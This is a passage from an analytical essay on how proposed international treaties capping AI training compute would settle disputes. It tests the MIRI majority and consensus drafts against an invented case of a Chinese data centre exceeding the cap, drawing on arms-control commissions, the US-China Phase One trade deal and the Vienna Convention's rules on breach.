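The first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. It would give an international agency an executive council of 15 members. Each permanent member of the Security Council would have a seat, and the other ten members would be elected for two years. This is the same membership structure as the Security Council's, but no member would have a veto. Each would have one vote, and a majority could approve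 a challenge inspection or find a violation. This treaty is called the majority draft below.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team, is the other draft, which requires consensus. Its executive council begins with two members, the United States and China. All of the council's "proactive" decisions need consensus, and either country can veto a decision by the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, the council still acts by "unanimous consensus".

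Both drafts prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same cap as in the invented case. They also require governments to report smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP before they start, and to include the training code. At its working speed of 3.96×10^18 FLOP per second, the Chinese data centre would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 42 minutes. So China could no longer defend nine days of heavy use by saying that the operator had trained three lawful models, unless it had reported three runs in advance. If it had reported none, the United States would only have to show that the chips had been training a model.

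China would still have two plausible defences. It could say that the centre had been answering users' queries, which needs no report. Or it could point to three properly reported runs, and the United States would have to show that the second and third had continued training the first model instead of starting new ones. Inspectors could probably settle either point if they were let in and given access to the training records.

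### The Chinese data centre under both drafts

The two drafts have almost identical complaint procedures. The United States notifies China, the executive council and the head of the inspectorate of its concern. China must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not satisfy the United States, it can ask the council to help settle the matter and can request a challenge inspection. Once the council approves an inspection, China has 24 hours to open the site.

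The last column of the table gives the days since training began, assuming the United States sends its notice the moment the run passes the cap, the five days start from that notice, and the executive council votes as soon as they end.

| Step | Majority draft | Consensus draft | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to China | United States | United States | 2.9 |
| Acknowledgement | Within 36 hours | Within 36 hours | 4.4 |
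| Explanation | Within 5 days | Within 5 days | 7.9 |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | 8 of 15 members | United States and China | 7.9, but no deadline |
| Choice of inspectors | United States and China must both approve them | United States and China must both approve them | No deadline |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the executive council's call | Within 24 hours of the executive council's call | 8.9 |
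| Ruling on the violation | Majority | United States and China, by implication | No deadline |

The run ends after about 8.8 days, so if China used all the time it was allowed, the inspectors would arrive nearly four hours after it ended. This is still fast for diplomacy, since the IAEA's Board took 454 days to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it non-compliant. Scher and colleagues based their five-day deadline for an explanation on the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they suggest that even five may be too long.

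Under both drafts, a party can move faster by requesting a challenge inspection without waiting for an explanation. If the United States did so when the run passed the cap, and the executive council agreed within the hour, inspectors could be inside before the end of the fourth day, with more than half of the run still to go. On paper, the deadlines are therefore short enough to catch a run in progress, but getting the council's approval is the harder part.

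#### If both countries must agree

Under the consensus draft, China can refuse to approve an inspection of its own data centre, in which case the 24-hour period never begins. The United States could do the same for the site in Texas, perhaps after hearing from a company worried about its trade secrets.

China could also prevent a ruling. The article on disputes lets the executive council determine that a party has broken the agreement, but doesn't say how the council must vote. The general rule on proactive decisions seems to apply, so China would have to vote to find itself in violation. The Coalition Technical Body could not rule in the council's place, because China could veto that decision as well.

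The veto would become more of a problem if the executive council grew. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states might join, and under consensus each new member could use its veto to protect its allies. If Russia were on the council, for example, it could cast the blocking vote for China.

#### If a majority decides

Under the majority draft, eight of fifteen votes are enough to send inspectors to China, even if China objects. The draft has no equivalent of the UN Charter's duty to abstain, so an accused state can vote on its own case, but it has only one vote.

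Whether majority rule helps the United States or China would depend on the elected members. If the executive council had the same members as the Security Council did in July 2026, the United States and its five NATO allies would need two more votes to inspect the Chinese data centre. To inspect the one in Texas, China would need eight of the nine votes outside NATO, including its own, so two abstentions would block it. Majority rule might therefore suit American officials better than they expect, at least until the next election of members.

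A finding of violation might take fewer votes than an inspection. For inspections, the draft requires a majority "of the Executive Council", which means eight votes. For other decisions, it requires only "a majority", with two-thirds of the members present. If that means a majority of those present and ten members attended, six could find a great power in violation. A few words could fix the ambiguity, but if it remained, a government found in violation would object to it first.

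Even after losing the vote, China would keep some control over the inspection. In both drafts the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and the inspectorate keeps lists of approved people. This would be a reasonable protection against spies if governments settled the lists in advance, but if China could reject each proposed team after the vote, it would regain its veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem by letting a state object to inspectors only before it receives notice of an inspection.

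During the 24 hours before access, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would be a sensible precaution against someone removing chips, but it would do less to contain the trained model, because the operator could send a copy over a network.

#### Switching off the chips without a verdict

Under both drafts, if the inspectorate concludes that it cannot tell whether chips are doing prohibited work, the operator must switch them off until the inspectorate can tell. This clause might matter more than the vote on a violation, because it applies without proof that a violation occurred. The IAEA's Board can similarly act without proof of diversion when inspectors are unable to verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material.

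Under the majority draft, the inspectorate's staff appear able to decide on a violation, subject to the executive council's oversight. They could order the Chinese centre to shut down on the second day because its power readings did not match any reported run. Under the consensus draft, China could veto that decision, and the United States could veto one about a centre in Texas.

Neither draft names the remedy that the invented case needs most, which is deletion of the finished model. An operator that surrendered its chips but kept a copy of the model would still have the more valuable of the two. An executive council that finds a violation may require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. These are only examples, so it could presumably order deletion too.

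### The case for consensus

Scher and colleagues chose a council of two because they think that no agreement can work without both countries and that neither will join unless the terms suit its security and economic interests. They also want the council to be small enough to change the rules quickly as the technology changes. In their view, requiring consensus also prevents anyone from relaxing the limits under short-term pressure.

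The United States and China would each be expected to rely mainly on their own intelligence services to check the other's compliance, rather than on the executive council. The Coalition Technical Body would have to give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered. China could veto a formal ruling, but its veto could not keep the power readings from American analysts.

For reported runs, the consensus draft also gives the accuser a veto. A run above 10^22 FLOP may not begin until on-site inspectors representing both countries have approved it in writing, so an American inspector at a Chinese data centre could refuse to sign. China's ability to block a ruling afterwards would matter much less, since starting without the signature would be an obvious violation. This is probably the best part of the draft, because the decision comes before training, when a refusal delays the operator but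 no finished model exists yet.

However, it works only where inspectors are present. A government that wanted to cheat would prefer an undeclared site. Challenge inspections are meant for searching such sites, but the consensus draft requires the suspected government's permission for them. American intelligence might find the site anyway, but its findings would do little to persuade other governments if Washington refused to share them.

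Both drafts allow governments to act on their own, up to military strikes. Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling first, but an accuser gains little by waiting if the accused can prevent a ruling. Their commentary compares the executive council to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The comparison fails on this point because the Board decides by majority, which is how it could report Iran over the objections of Russia and China.

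### The case for majority rule

The book's drafters present their text as an illustration and say they are not policymakers or experts in international law. Majority rule is easy to defend given their beliefs. If a single violation could kill everyone, as they believe, a rule that lets the suspect refuse an inspection is indefensible. Baruch made much the same argument about the atomic bomb.

Both governments could now give the answer Gromyko gave Baruch. The United States already objects to global control of AI and to rulings by trade judges. It is hard to imagine the Senate consenting to a treaty that would let eight foreign governments send inspectors into an American company's data centre. China refused to appear before the South China Sea arbitrators. Both could also point out that most of the fifteen members would have no advanced AI of their own and little to lose from inspecting other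 countries' systems.

Majority rule could also fail if too many members abstained. When Russia accused the United States of a biological weapons programme in 2022, all ten elected members of the Security Council abstained. Under the majority draft, ten abstentions would defeat any request for a challenge inspection, because a request needs eight votes and the permanent members have only five. An accused government could therefore avoid inspection without a veto if enough other members were afraid of offending it.

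*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) concludes from experience with nuclear inspection that rules for AI should include some way to stop powerful actors from shielding themselves. The majority draft comes closer to this than the consensus draft, but that makes the two members it needs much less likely to join.

### Inspections that need no approval

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids that choice, at least for inspections. Any party can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the accused party has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the executive council's members, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

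An abstention counts against an inspection under the majority draft but in favor of it under the chemical weapons rule. Under the chemical weapons rule, the ten governments that preferred not to take sides in 2022 would have let the inspectors through by abstaining.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention and quote a party's right to request one. But their draft requires consensus, so the accused party can refuse. Under the convention's rule, both parties to the dispute would have stood aside, leaving nobody on the two-member council to object, and every requested inspection would have gone ahead. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would discourage either government from using them to harass the other. On the 15-member executive council, the convention's rule would require 12 votes to stop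 an inspection.

Chemical weapons inspectors take longer to get inside. The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before they land, and then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. With travel, this can take more than five days. In the invented case, if an inspection were requested when the run passed the cap, inspectors would enter the data centre at about the time the training finished. The drafts' 24-hour limit is better suited to AI, and negotiators could combine it with the chemical weapons rule on voting.

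#### Why nobody has asked for one

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, although the United States has publicly accused Russia and others of violating it. Governments have seldom explained why they haven't requested one, but several reasons seem likely.

An accusing state might be wrong, or might appear wrong because the inspection came too late to find evidence. In 1993, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the United States insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi officials searched the ship with American experts present and found none. China demanded an apology and did not get one, and Chinese accounts of American intelligence still mention the episode. A challenge inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser in the same way, and if the accused state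 were guilty, it would also have an official report in its favour.

Accusers can also take milder steps than demanding an inspection. After a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the chemical weapons inspectorate to confirm which substance it was, but did not demand an inspection in Russia. In 2021, after the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 countries put formal questions to Moscow under the convention, and Russia responded with questions of its own. A demand for an inspection could just as easily have drawn a counter-demand, and the United States has many sensitive chemical and military sites that it would not want Russians to visit, even as members of an international organisation's staff.

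American law could also obstruct inspections. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for making private companies comply with a treaty. The same statute lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if it might threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, so a refusal would violate it, but inspectors could hardly enter by force. Congress could attach the same condition to an AI agreement, and China would then have good reason to claim an equivalent right.

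The rule may still have deterred some governments from cheating, though nobody can count those cases. The lack of requests does show that removing the accused's veto is not enough if other governments are unwilling to request inspections. They might be more willing under an AI agreement if challenge inspections were routine from the first year, because requesting one would then not amount to a public accusation.

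Negotiators would also have to rewrite the rules on what inspectors may see. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an accused state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still examine the tanks and pipes, but nearly all the evidence at a data centre is on the computers. If inspectors found 10,000 H100s logged off, they would learn little more than they already knew from their meters.

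### Drafts with no one to decide

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is an earlier draft with the same cap of 10^24 FLOP. It is meant as a template, borrows in part from the nuclear and chemical treaties, and leaves the creation of an international agency to later negotiations. Until those negotiations succeeded, no international body would inspect a suspected site or vote on a violation. Parties to a dispute would consult each other and try to settle it by negotiation or by "other peaceful means of the parties' choice". If China chose to keep negotiating, the United States could not make it accept another way of settling the dispute.

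Such a dispute could quickly stall over the draft's definition of a FLOP, which Miotti defined as an operation at 32-bit precision. The run in the invented case used 16-bit precision, so China's lawyers could argue that hardly any of its 3×10^24 operations counted towards the cap. The United States would reply that this defeats the purpose of the treaty. It would have a good case, but there would be nobody to decide it. The two MIRI drafts avoid this loophole by counting the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

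Miotti's draft would require governments to report to the Security Council anyone they suspected of developing highly dangerous AI. A permanent member accused in such a report could still use its veto. The accused could also block action under the proposal by Scher and colleagues. They suggest that their executive council could pass its recommendations on to the UN, but it would first need the accused's consent to make any.

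Other proposals from 2026 focus more on who should lead an agreement than on how it would settle disputes. In May, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). That would put China in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946, which faced joining an institution where its rival had the upper hand. Rufo Guerreschi leads a coalition that wants Trump and Xi to head a global AI treaty inspired by the Baruch Plan. Joint leadership might remove that disadvantage, but if every decision required joint consent, it would also bring back the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

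*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) looks to a different model: START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The paper considers it perhaps the closest precedent for a treaty limiting AI. START had no executive council or judge. Each side could carry out a fixed number of inspections on the other's territory without a vote, and the two countries took disagreements about the findings to a commission made up of both of them.

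## Settling disputes in two-party commissions

START's commission was one of several in which American and Soviet officials argued over compliance. The earliest, the Standing Consultative Commission, handled disputes under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles.

Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and a staff of advisers. The delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and sooner if either commissioner asked. They did not vote, because any disagreement would have ended in a tie with no judge to break it. Sessions were private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Privacy let officials discuss weapons they would not have described in public and let a government stop a disputed activity without admitting it had been wrong.

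Two-party commissions settled disputes fairly well in the 1970s. When Washington asked about new Soviet missile silos, Moscow replied that they were launch control centres, and American analysts eventually agreed. In 1975 the United States complained that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar to track long-range missiles in flight. The Soviet Union conceded nothing, but the activity soon stopped.

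According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the commission was particularly active under President Carter, but President Reagan's administration played down its role from 1981. Everard adds that press reports of Soviet cheating made useful dialogue harder. Many in the Reagan administration wanted to scrap the commission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

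### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar station under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, where they would be of little use for directing a defence of the interior. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that this one was almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern border. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty, according to a classified report that The Washington Times obtained and described in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

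The Soviet Union said the station would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by planning a new radar at Fylingdales in England. The United States replied that it was only modernising a station that predated the treaty.

Soviet officials knew that their explanation was false. In a note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, the official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar did contradict the ABM Treaty because its antenna faced inland. Another Soviet paper, also published by the university, set out what Moscow might ask for in return for giving up the radar. As a last resort, the Soviet Union could dismantle the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. The paper recommended keeping the other American accusations off the summit agenda and sending them to the commission.

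In 1987 the Soviet Union took the extraordinary step of letting a group of Americans tour the secret site. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* reported that the visitors were unimpressed by the workmanship. Moscow later made its offer in public, proposing to dismantle the radar in exchange for nine or ten more years of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. It also proposed turning the station into a space research centre. The United States publicly insisted on complete destruction. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* complained that "the Americans are determined to make the Russians lose face".

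In private the Americans were more flexible. A State Department memorandum describes an idea the two foreign ministers had discussed, under which experts would inventory the site, dismantle whatever was incompatible with the treaty and leave the rest.

In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar station without conditions. That month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar after all, and that the builders had chosen the site for convenience and to save money (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). On 23 October Shevardnadze publicly called it "a clear violation" and said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Dismantling began in 1990 (Los Angeles Times,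 *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

The commission had received the complaint, but foreign ministers and heads of government settled it, six years later.

### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001, which left the parties with their own intelligence and a Special Verification Commission.

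American officials told Russia in 2013 that it had tested a forbidden cruise missile, and they made the accusation public in July 2014. The commission did not meet about it until November 2016, when it held its first session in thirteen years. It met again in December 2017. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet obligations, also attended, but the dispute was between the United States and Russia.

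The United States at first declined to name the missile in public, to protect its sources, but said it had given Russia enough detail to identify it. Russia denied that it had received enough. In late 2017 American officials named the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could not fly 500 kilometres.

In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had concealed the range of its 9M729 missile. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. By his account, Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the missile's launcher and canister near Moscow and gave its maximum range as 480 kilometres. The United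 States and its allies did not attend, because looking at a canister does not show how far a missile can fly. The United States wanted Russia to destroy the missiles under verification.

Russia's main counter-accusation was that the launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers lacked the necessary software and equipment. It left the treaty on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later it fired a Tomahawk from a launcher of the same family in California. The Pentagon said that the configuration was different from the one in Romania, which may well be true, but Russia had never been able to check.

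### The New START commission

The dispute over New START began over inspections rather than a hidden weapon. The treaty, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each 18 on-site inspections a year. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year.

The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the commission held its last session in October 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States tried to restart inspections. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to them, saying that Western sanctions, visa rules and airspace closures kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. American officials replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming. The commission was the obvious place to settle this dispute, and the two governments had agreed to meet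 in Cairo from 29 November, but Russia called off the session the day before it was due to start.

In January 2023 the State Department formally accused Russia of breaking the treaty by refusing inspections and refusing to meet. The United States had converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers so that they no longer counted under the treaty, and Russia had long complained that it could not confirm the conversions were irreversible. On 21 February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said that the West wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia while inspecting its nuclear bases, and that it had helped Ukraine attack those bases. Russia promised to respect the warhead limit. The commission had not met again when the treaty expired in February 2026.

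### Why the radar dispute ended differently

Gorbachev had more to gain from a settlement than Putin did. According to Arms Control Wonk, he "wanted and needed" a treaty cutting strategic forces, and the United States would not conclude one while the radar stood. The Soviet Union also wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty, which it hoped would restrain American work on space-based defences. Putin's government had complained for years that the INF Treaty barred Russia from having missiles that its neighbours were building. The Trump administration had a similar complaint about China, which had never joined the treaty. By 2018 neither party valued the treaty enough to give up much to keep it.

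The radar was also much easier to judge. It stood in one place, satellites could photograph it, and its direction could be checked on a map. Judging a missile's range requires knowing what is inside it and using test data that the accuser wants to keep secret. The training run in the invented case is more like the missile, because a data centre that trained one model looks the same from above as one that trained three.

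The Soviet Union lost little militarily by giving up the radar. The station never went into operation, so the six-year dispute did the United States little harm, and demolishing the station fully reversed the violation. An AI model, by contrast, is ready to use on the ninth day, and deleting one copy does not prove that any others are gone.

Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Gorbachev was also changing Soviet policy on many subjects at once, and an earlier leader with the same treaties at stake might have kept building the radar. But commission procedures were much the same in all three cases, so they can hardly explain why only one was settled.

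### How Phase One settles a dispute

The closest thing to such a commission between the United States and China is in the *Economic and Trade Agreement* (2020), usually called Phase One. The two countries signed it on 15 January 2020, after two years of rising tariffs. China promised to protect intellectual property, stop pressing foreign companies to hand over technology and buy more American goods. Chapter 7 sets out how to deal with violations.

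Each government has a dispute office, headed by a deputy trade representative in Washington and a vice minister in Beijing. USTR set up the American one in February 2020. Under the chapter, officials are to meet monthly, the two office heads quarterly, and the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier every six months.

A government that believes the other has broken the agreement sends a written "appeal" to the other's office, so the accused government is the first to assess its own conduct. If officials cannot settle the matter, it goes to the two heads of office, then to the trade representative and the vice premier. The appeal stays confidential. Either side can request information, and the other must respond in writing within 15 working days but does not have to hand over anything confidential.

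If the top officials also fail to settle the dispute, the two sides discuss how to respond to the complainant's losses. If they still disagree, the complainant may suspend one of its obligations or take another "proportionate" measure on its own. It must base its action on facts provided during the consultations. Before the measure takes effect, the accused can call one more urgent meeting.

Under the text, if the accused government thinks the complainant acted in good faith, it must accept the penalty without retaliating or challenging it, even if it thinks the complainant is mistaken. If it thinks the complainant acted in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the whole agreement.

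The rule is meant to prevent a spiral of retaliation. It makes the outcome of a dispute depend on whether the agreement is still worth keeping rather than on whether a violation occurred. An accused government, even an innocent one, will accept a penalty that harms it less than losing the agreement would. If the agreement is worth little to it, even a justified penalty will make it leave.

*The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter*, published on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog when the deal's text came out in 2020, points out that the chapter provides for no neutral ruling and questions whether it adds much. The Trump administration already imposed tariffs when it disliked Chinese practices. Without a neutral ruling, according to the post, there was little reason to expect China to respond differently to tariffs imposed under the deal.

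### How Phase One fared

China's purchases were an easy test of the chapter because anyone could count them. China had agreed to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels. It fulfilled 60 per cent of its goods commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), which attributes the shortfall partly to the pandemic and partly to China's search for other suppliers of food and energy. China's State Council Information Office (2025) maintained that China had "upheld the spirit of contract" despite adverse conditions, and accused Washington of policies meant to contain and suppress it.

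If either government ever filed an appeal, it kept the appeal confidential, as the chapter requires. In October 2025 the United States announced an investigation of China's compliance under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US government to impose tariffs after its own inquiry (USTR, 2025). Unlike an appeal, this process was public, and USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) invited comments and gave notice of a hearing.

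The law firm Baker Botts (2025) was surprised that the notice never mentioned Chapter 7. The notice referred only to American "engagement with China" over the previous five years. The firm noted that under the chapter a complainant "may" submit an appeal, so the procedure seems optional. It asked whether Washington had tried the procedure or thought it futile.

The timing suggests another motive. Trump was about to meet Xi, and observers saw the investigation as possible leverage, according to Transport Topics' *US Pushes Ahead With China Trade Probe Despite Truce*. The two presidents agreed on a trade truce at the end of October, but Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the investigation would continue. In February 2026 he said it could lead to new tariffs. China's commerce ministry told Washington to "not shift blame", according to *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade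 deal* (Wang, 2026). The Congressional Research Service recorded no determination in its update of 21 May 2026, seven months after the investigation began.

China also used its own law, opening two investigations in March 2026 into American trade measures, some of which it said might violate agreements between the two countries. It later gave itself until 27 December to finish, according to People's Daily's *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27* (2026). Each government was now investigating the other and would judge the results of its own investigations. Gulf Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reports that in November the Trump administration told a senior Chinese official that Beijing must immediately carry out its commitments under the 2025 truce.

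Chapter 7 of the Phase One agreement gave the United States little that it did not already have under Section 301. Both processes end in tariffs or something similar, but under Section 301 the United States does not have to wait for a Chinese office to assess its complaint. Section 301 also carries less risk, because if the United States imposes a tariff outside Chapter 7, China has remedies other than withdrawing from the agreement. A complainant has reason to use a commission only if it wants the other side's explanation or has promised to hear one before acting, and Phase One contains no such promise.

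A newer two-party body, the Board of Trade, has produced results more quickly. The two governments set it up in 2026 to manage trade in goods they do not consider sensitive, and USTR took public comments on it until July. By late September each side had listed about $30 billion of the other's products for tariff cuts, from American hair products to Chinese toys, according to Scripps News' *US and China release $60 billion nonsensitive product lists for tariff cuts* (2026). The board arranges exchanges that benefit both countries and leaves out sensitive goods, so its progress is weak evidence that the two could settle an accusation about AI.

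### The Chinese data centre under Phase One rules

In this example, the invented AI agreement has a dispute chapter copied from Phase One, with technology officials in place of trade officials. The United States files its appeal when the Chinese training run passes the cap. The last column of the table shows the number of days since training began, if everyone uses all the time allowed.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Day |
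|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | United States | None set | 2.9 |
| Assessment | China's dispute office | 10 working days from receipt | About 17 |
| First talks | Designated officials | 21 days from receipt | 23.9 |
| Second talks | Deputy and vice minister | 45 days from receipt | 47.9 |
| Top-level meeting | Minister and vice premier | 30 days from request | 77.9 |
| Talks on a response | Both governments | No deadline | Open |

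The run ends on day 8.8, before China's office has to finish its assessment. The office has ten working days on the Chinese calendar, so it would get about another week if an appeal were filed just before the National Day holiday in October. The data centre could complete eight such runs by the top-level meeting. The Congressional Research Service puts the whole process at 90 days, somewhat longer than the deadlines in the table.

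Phase One also has an urgent route, in which either side's top official can take a matter straight to the other. The two must meet within 30 days, which here means by day 32.9. If they cannot arrange a meeting in time, the complainant may act at once. This rule is useful because the accused gains nothing by staying away. Under New START, by contrast, Russia could cancel the Cairo session without giving the United States any new right under the treaty.

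The requirement to act on facts provided during the consultations would create a problem for American intelligence officers. Confidential sessions would keep their evidence from the press and other governments, but not from China, the one country that could shut down the source. The officers might show satellite images, which reveal little about training, and hold back the evidence that the run produced a single model. China could withhold the training records as confidential, which would leave the inconclusive power readings as the only facts both sides had.

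After the talks failed, the United States could respond by letting an American company exceed the cap by the same amount. That would be proportionate, but the world would have two oversized models instead of one. Withholding chip licences would serve the purpose of the agreement better. If China thought the Americans had honestly misread the meters, it would have to accept losing the chips, even if its operator had trained three lawful models. It would more likely accuse the United States of bad faith and threaten to leave the agreement.

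In the Texas version, China files the appeal and an American office assesses it. The company refuses to open its records, and after a failed meeting China stops licensing rare earth exports to the United States. American officials would have to accept this without retaliating or give up the limit on Chinese training. The United States could comfortably support such a rule in 2020 because China made most of the promises in Phase One. Under a cap that bound both countries equally, the United States would face about as many complaints as it filed.

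Secrecy would also weaken reputational pressure, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes would be the main reason great powers comply with an AI agreement. A confidential accusation harms a reputation only if the accuser can eventually publish it. But publication makes an admission more damaging to the accused, as the argument about losing face over Krasnoyarsk showed. Negotiators could set a period of private talks, perhaps two weeks, after which either side could release the complaint and the reply.

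### Could the AI incident channel become a commission?

The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 lets them pass messages. A commission would also need named delegations, regular meetings and a duty to answer questions. Above all, the two countries would first have to agree on limits.

The two countries could add most of this in stages. They could first agree on what counts as an incident, then meet regularly to review past reports. Under a 1998 agreement, American and Chinese officers already hold similar meetings to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. These talks involve no judge or votes, and they have given each side a regular chance to raise its complaints.

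Those talks also tend to stop when relations are bad. China did not attend a session in December 2020, and it cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024. An AI commission that China or the United States could boycott for twenty months would be useless in a dispute about a nine-day training run. Phase One's rule on missed meetings would help if both governments accepted it before a dispute arose.

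Who handles a dispute also affects how it is settled. The September talks between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He covered AI, trade and critical minerals together, according to Al-Monitor's *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026). Officials responsible for all three subjects could offer the accused country something it wanted in return for backing down, as the United States did with the strategic arms treaty in 1989. They might also overlook a violation to protect a trade deal. Technical staff meeting separately would be less tempted to do that, but they could offer only a better reading of the monitoring data.

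As a modest first step, engineers from both countries could agree on how to tell one training run from three. They could work from old training records that both governments are willing to share, before any limit exists or either side has been accused of breaking it. If they agreed on which logs an operator must keep, a later commission would at least know which records to request.

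## Suspension, withdrawal and other remedies a state can take alone

A commission can settle a dispute only while both governments are willing to meet and want to keep the agreement. If talks fail and the accused government can veto action in the Security Council, the other can still act alone. It can stop keeping its own promises, withhold something the accused government wants, or leave the agreement. International law sets conditions for each step, but the government taking the step is usually the first to judge whether it has met them.

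### When one side's breach frees the other

The main rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Under Article 60, a state may respond to a "material breach" by stopping its own performance. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty without legal grounds or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose.

This definition depends on the importance of the rule, not the size of the violation. A training run 1 per cent over the compute cap would therefore violate an essential provision, as would a run at three times the cap. A treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60, so negotiators could set a margin, perhaps 10 per cent over the cap, within which neither side may suspend any part of the agreement.

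In a two-party treaty, the injured state may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. If the AI agreement had more parties, Article 60 would offer three narrower options:

- The other parties may unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party may suspend its own performance towards everyone if a breach by one "radically changes the position of every party".

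Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example of the last kind, and a compute cap would fit too. The United States could not stop observing the cap towards China while still observing it towards Britain, because any model over the cap would break the commitment to both. Ending the treaty would still require all the other parties to agree.

Before acting, the injured state must give written notice of what it intends to do and why, then wait three months except in cases of "special urgency". If the accused state objects, the two must seek a peaceful solution. Washington would surely claim urgency, because the hypothetical Chinese data centre could complete ten more runs in three months. Washington also could not delay for long, since a state that knows of a breach and carries on as if the treaty were intact can lose the right to invoke that breach.

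The United States signed the convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) quotes the State Department's position that many of the convention's provisions are customary law. China joined in 1997 but rejected Article 66, which sends unresolved disputes to conciliation or, in a few cases, to the ICJ. Both governments thus broadly accept the rules on breach, but neither has agreed to let a third party apply them.

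Governments that apply these rules to their own disputes can easily get them wrong. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, mainly on environmental grounds, and Czechoslovakia started building its own diversion. Hungary declared the treaty over in May 1992, on six days' notice, and that October Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river. The ICJ ruled in 1997 that both had broken the law and that the treaty was still in force. Hungary had no right to stop work, and it had declared the treaty over too soon, because Czechoslovakia had built the diversion but not yet used it. Czechoslovakia's later diversion of the river was a disproportionate response.

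By the same reasoning, if China were building a data centre large enough for a training run above the cap, the United States could not end an AI agreement over it until the run took place.

### Countermeasures

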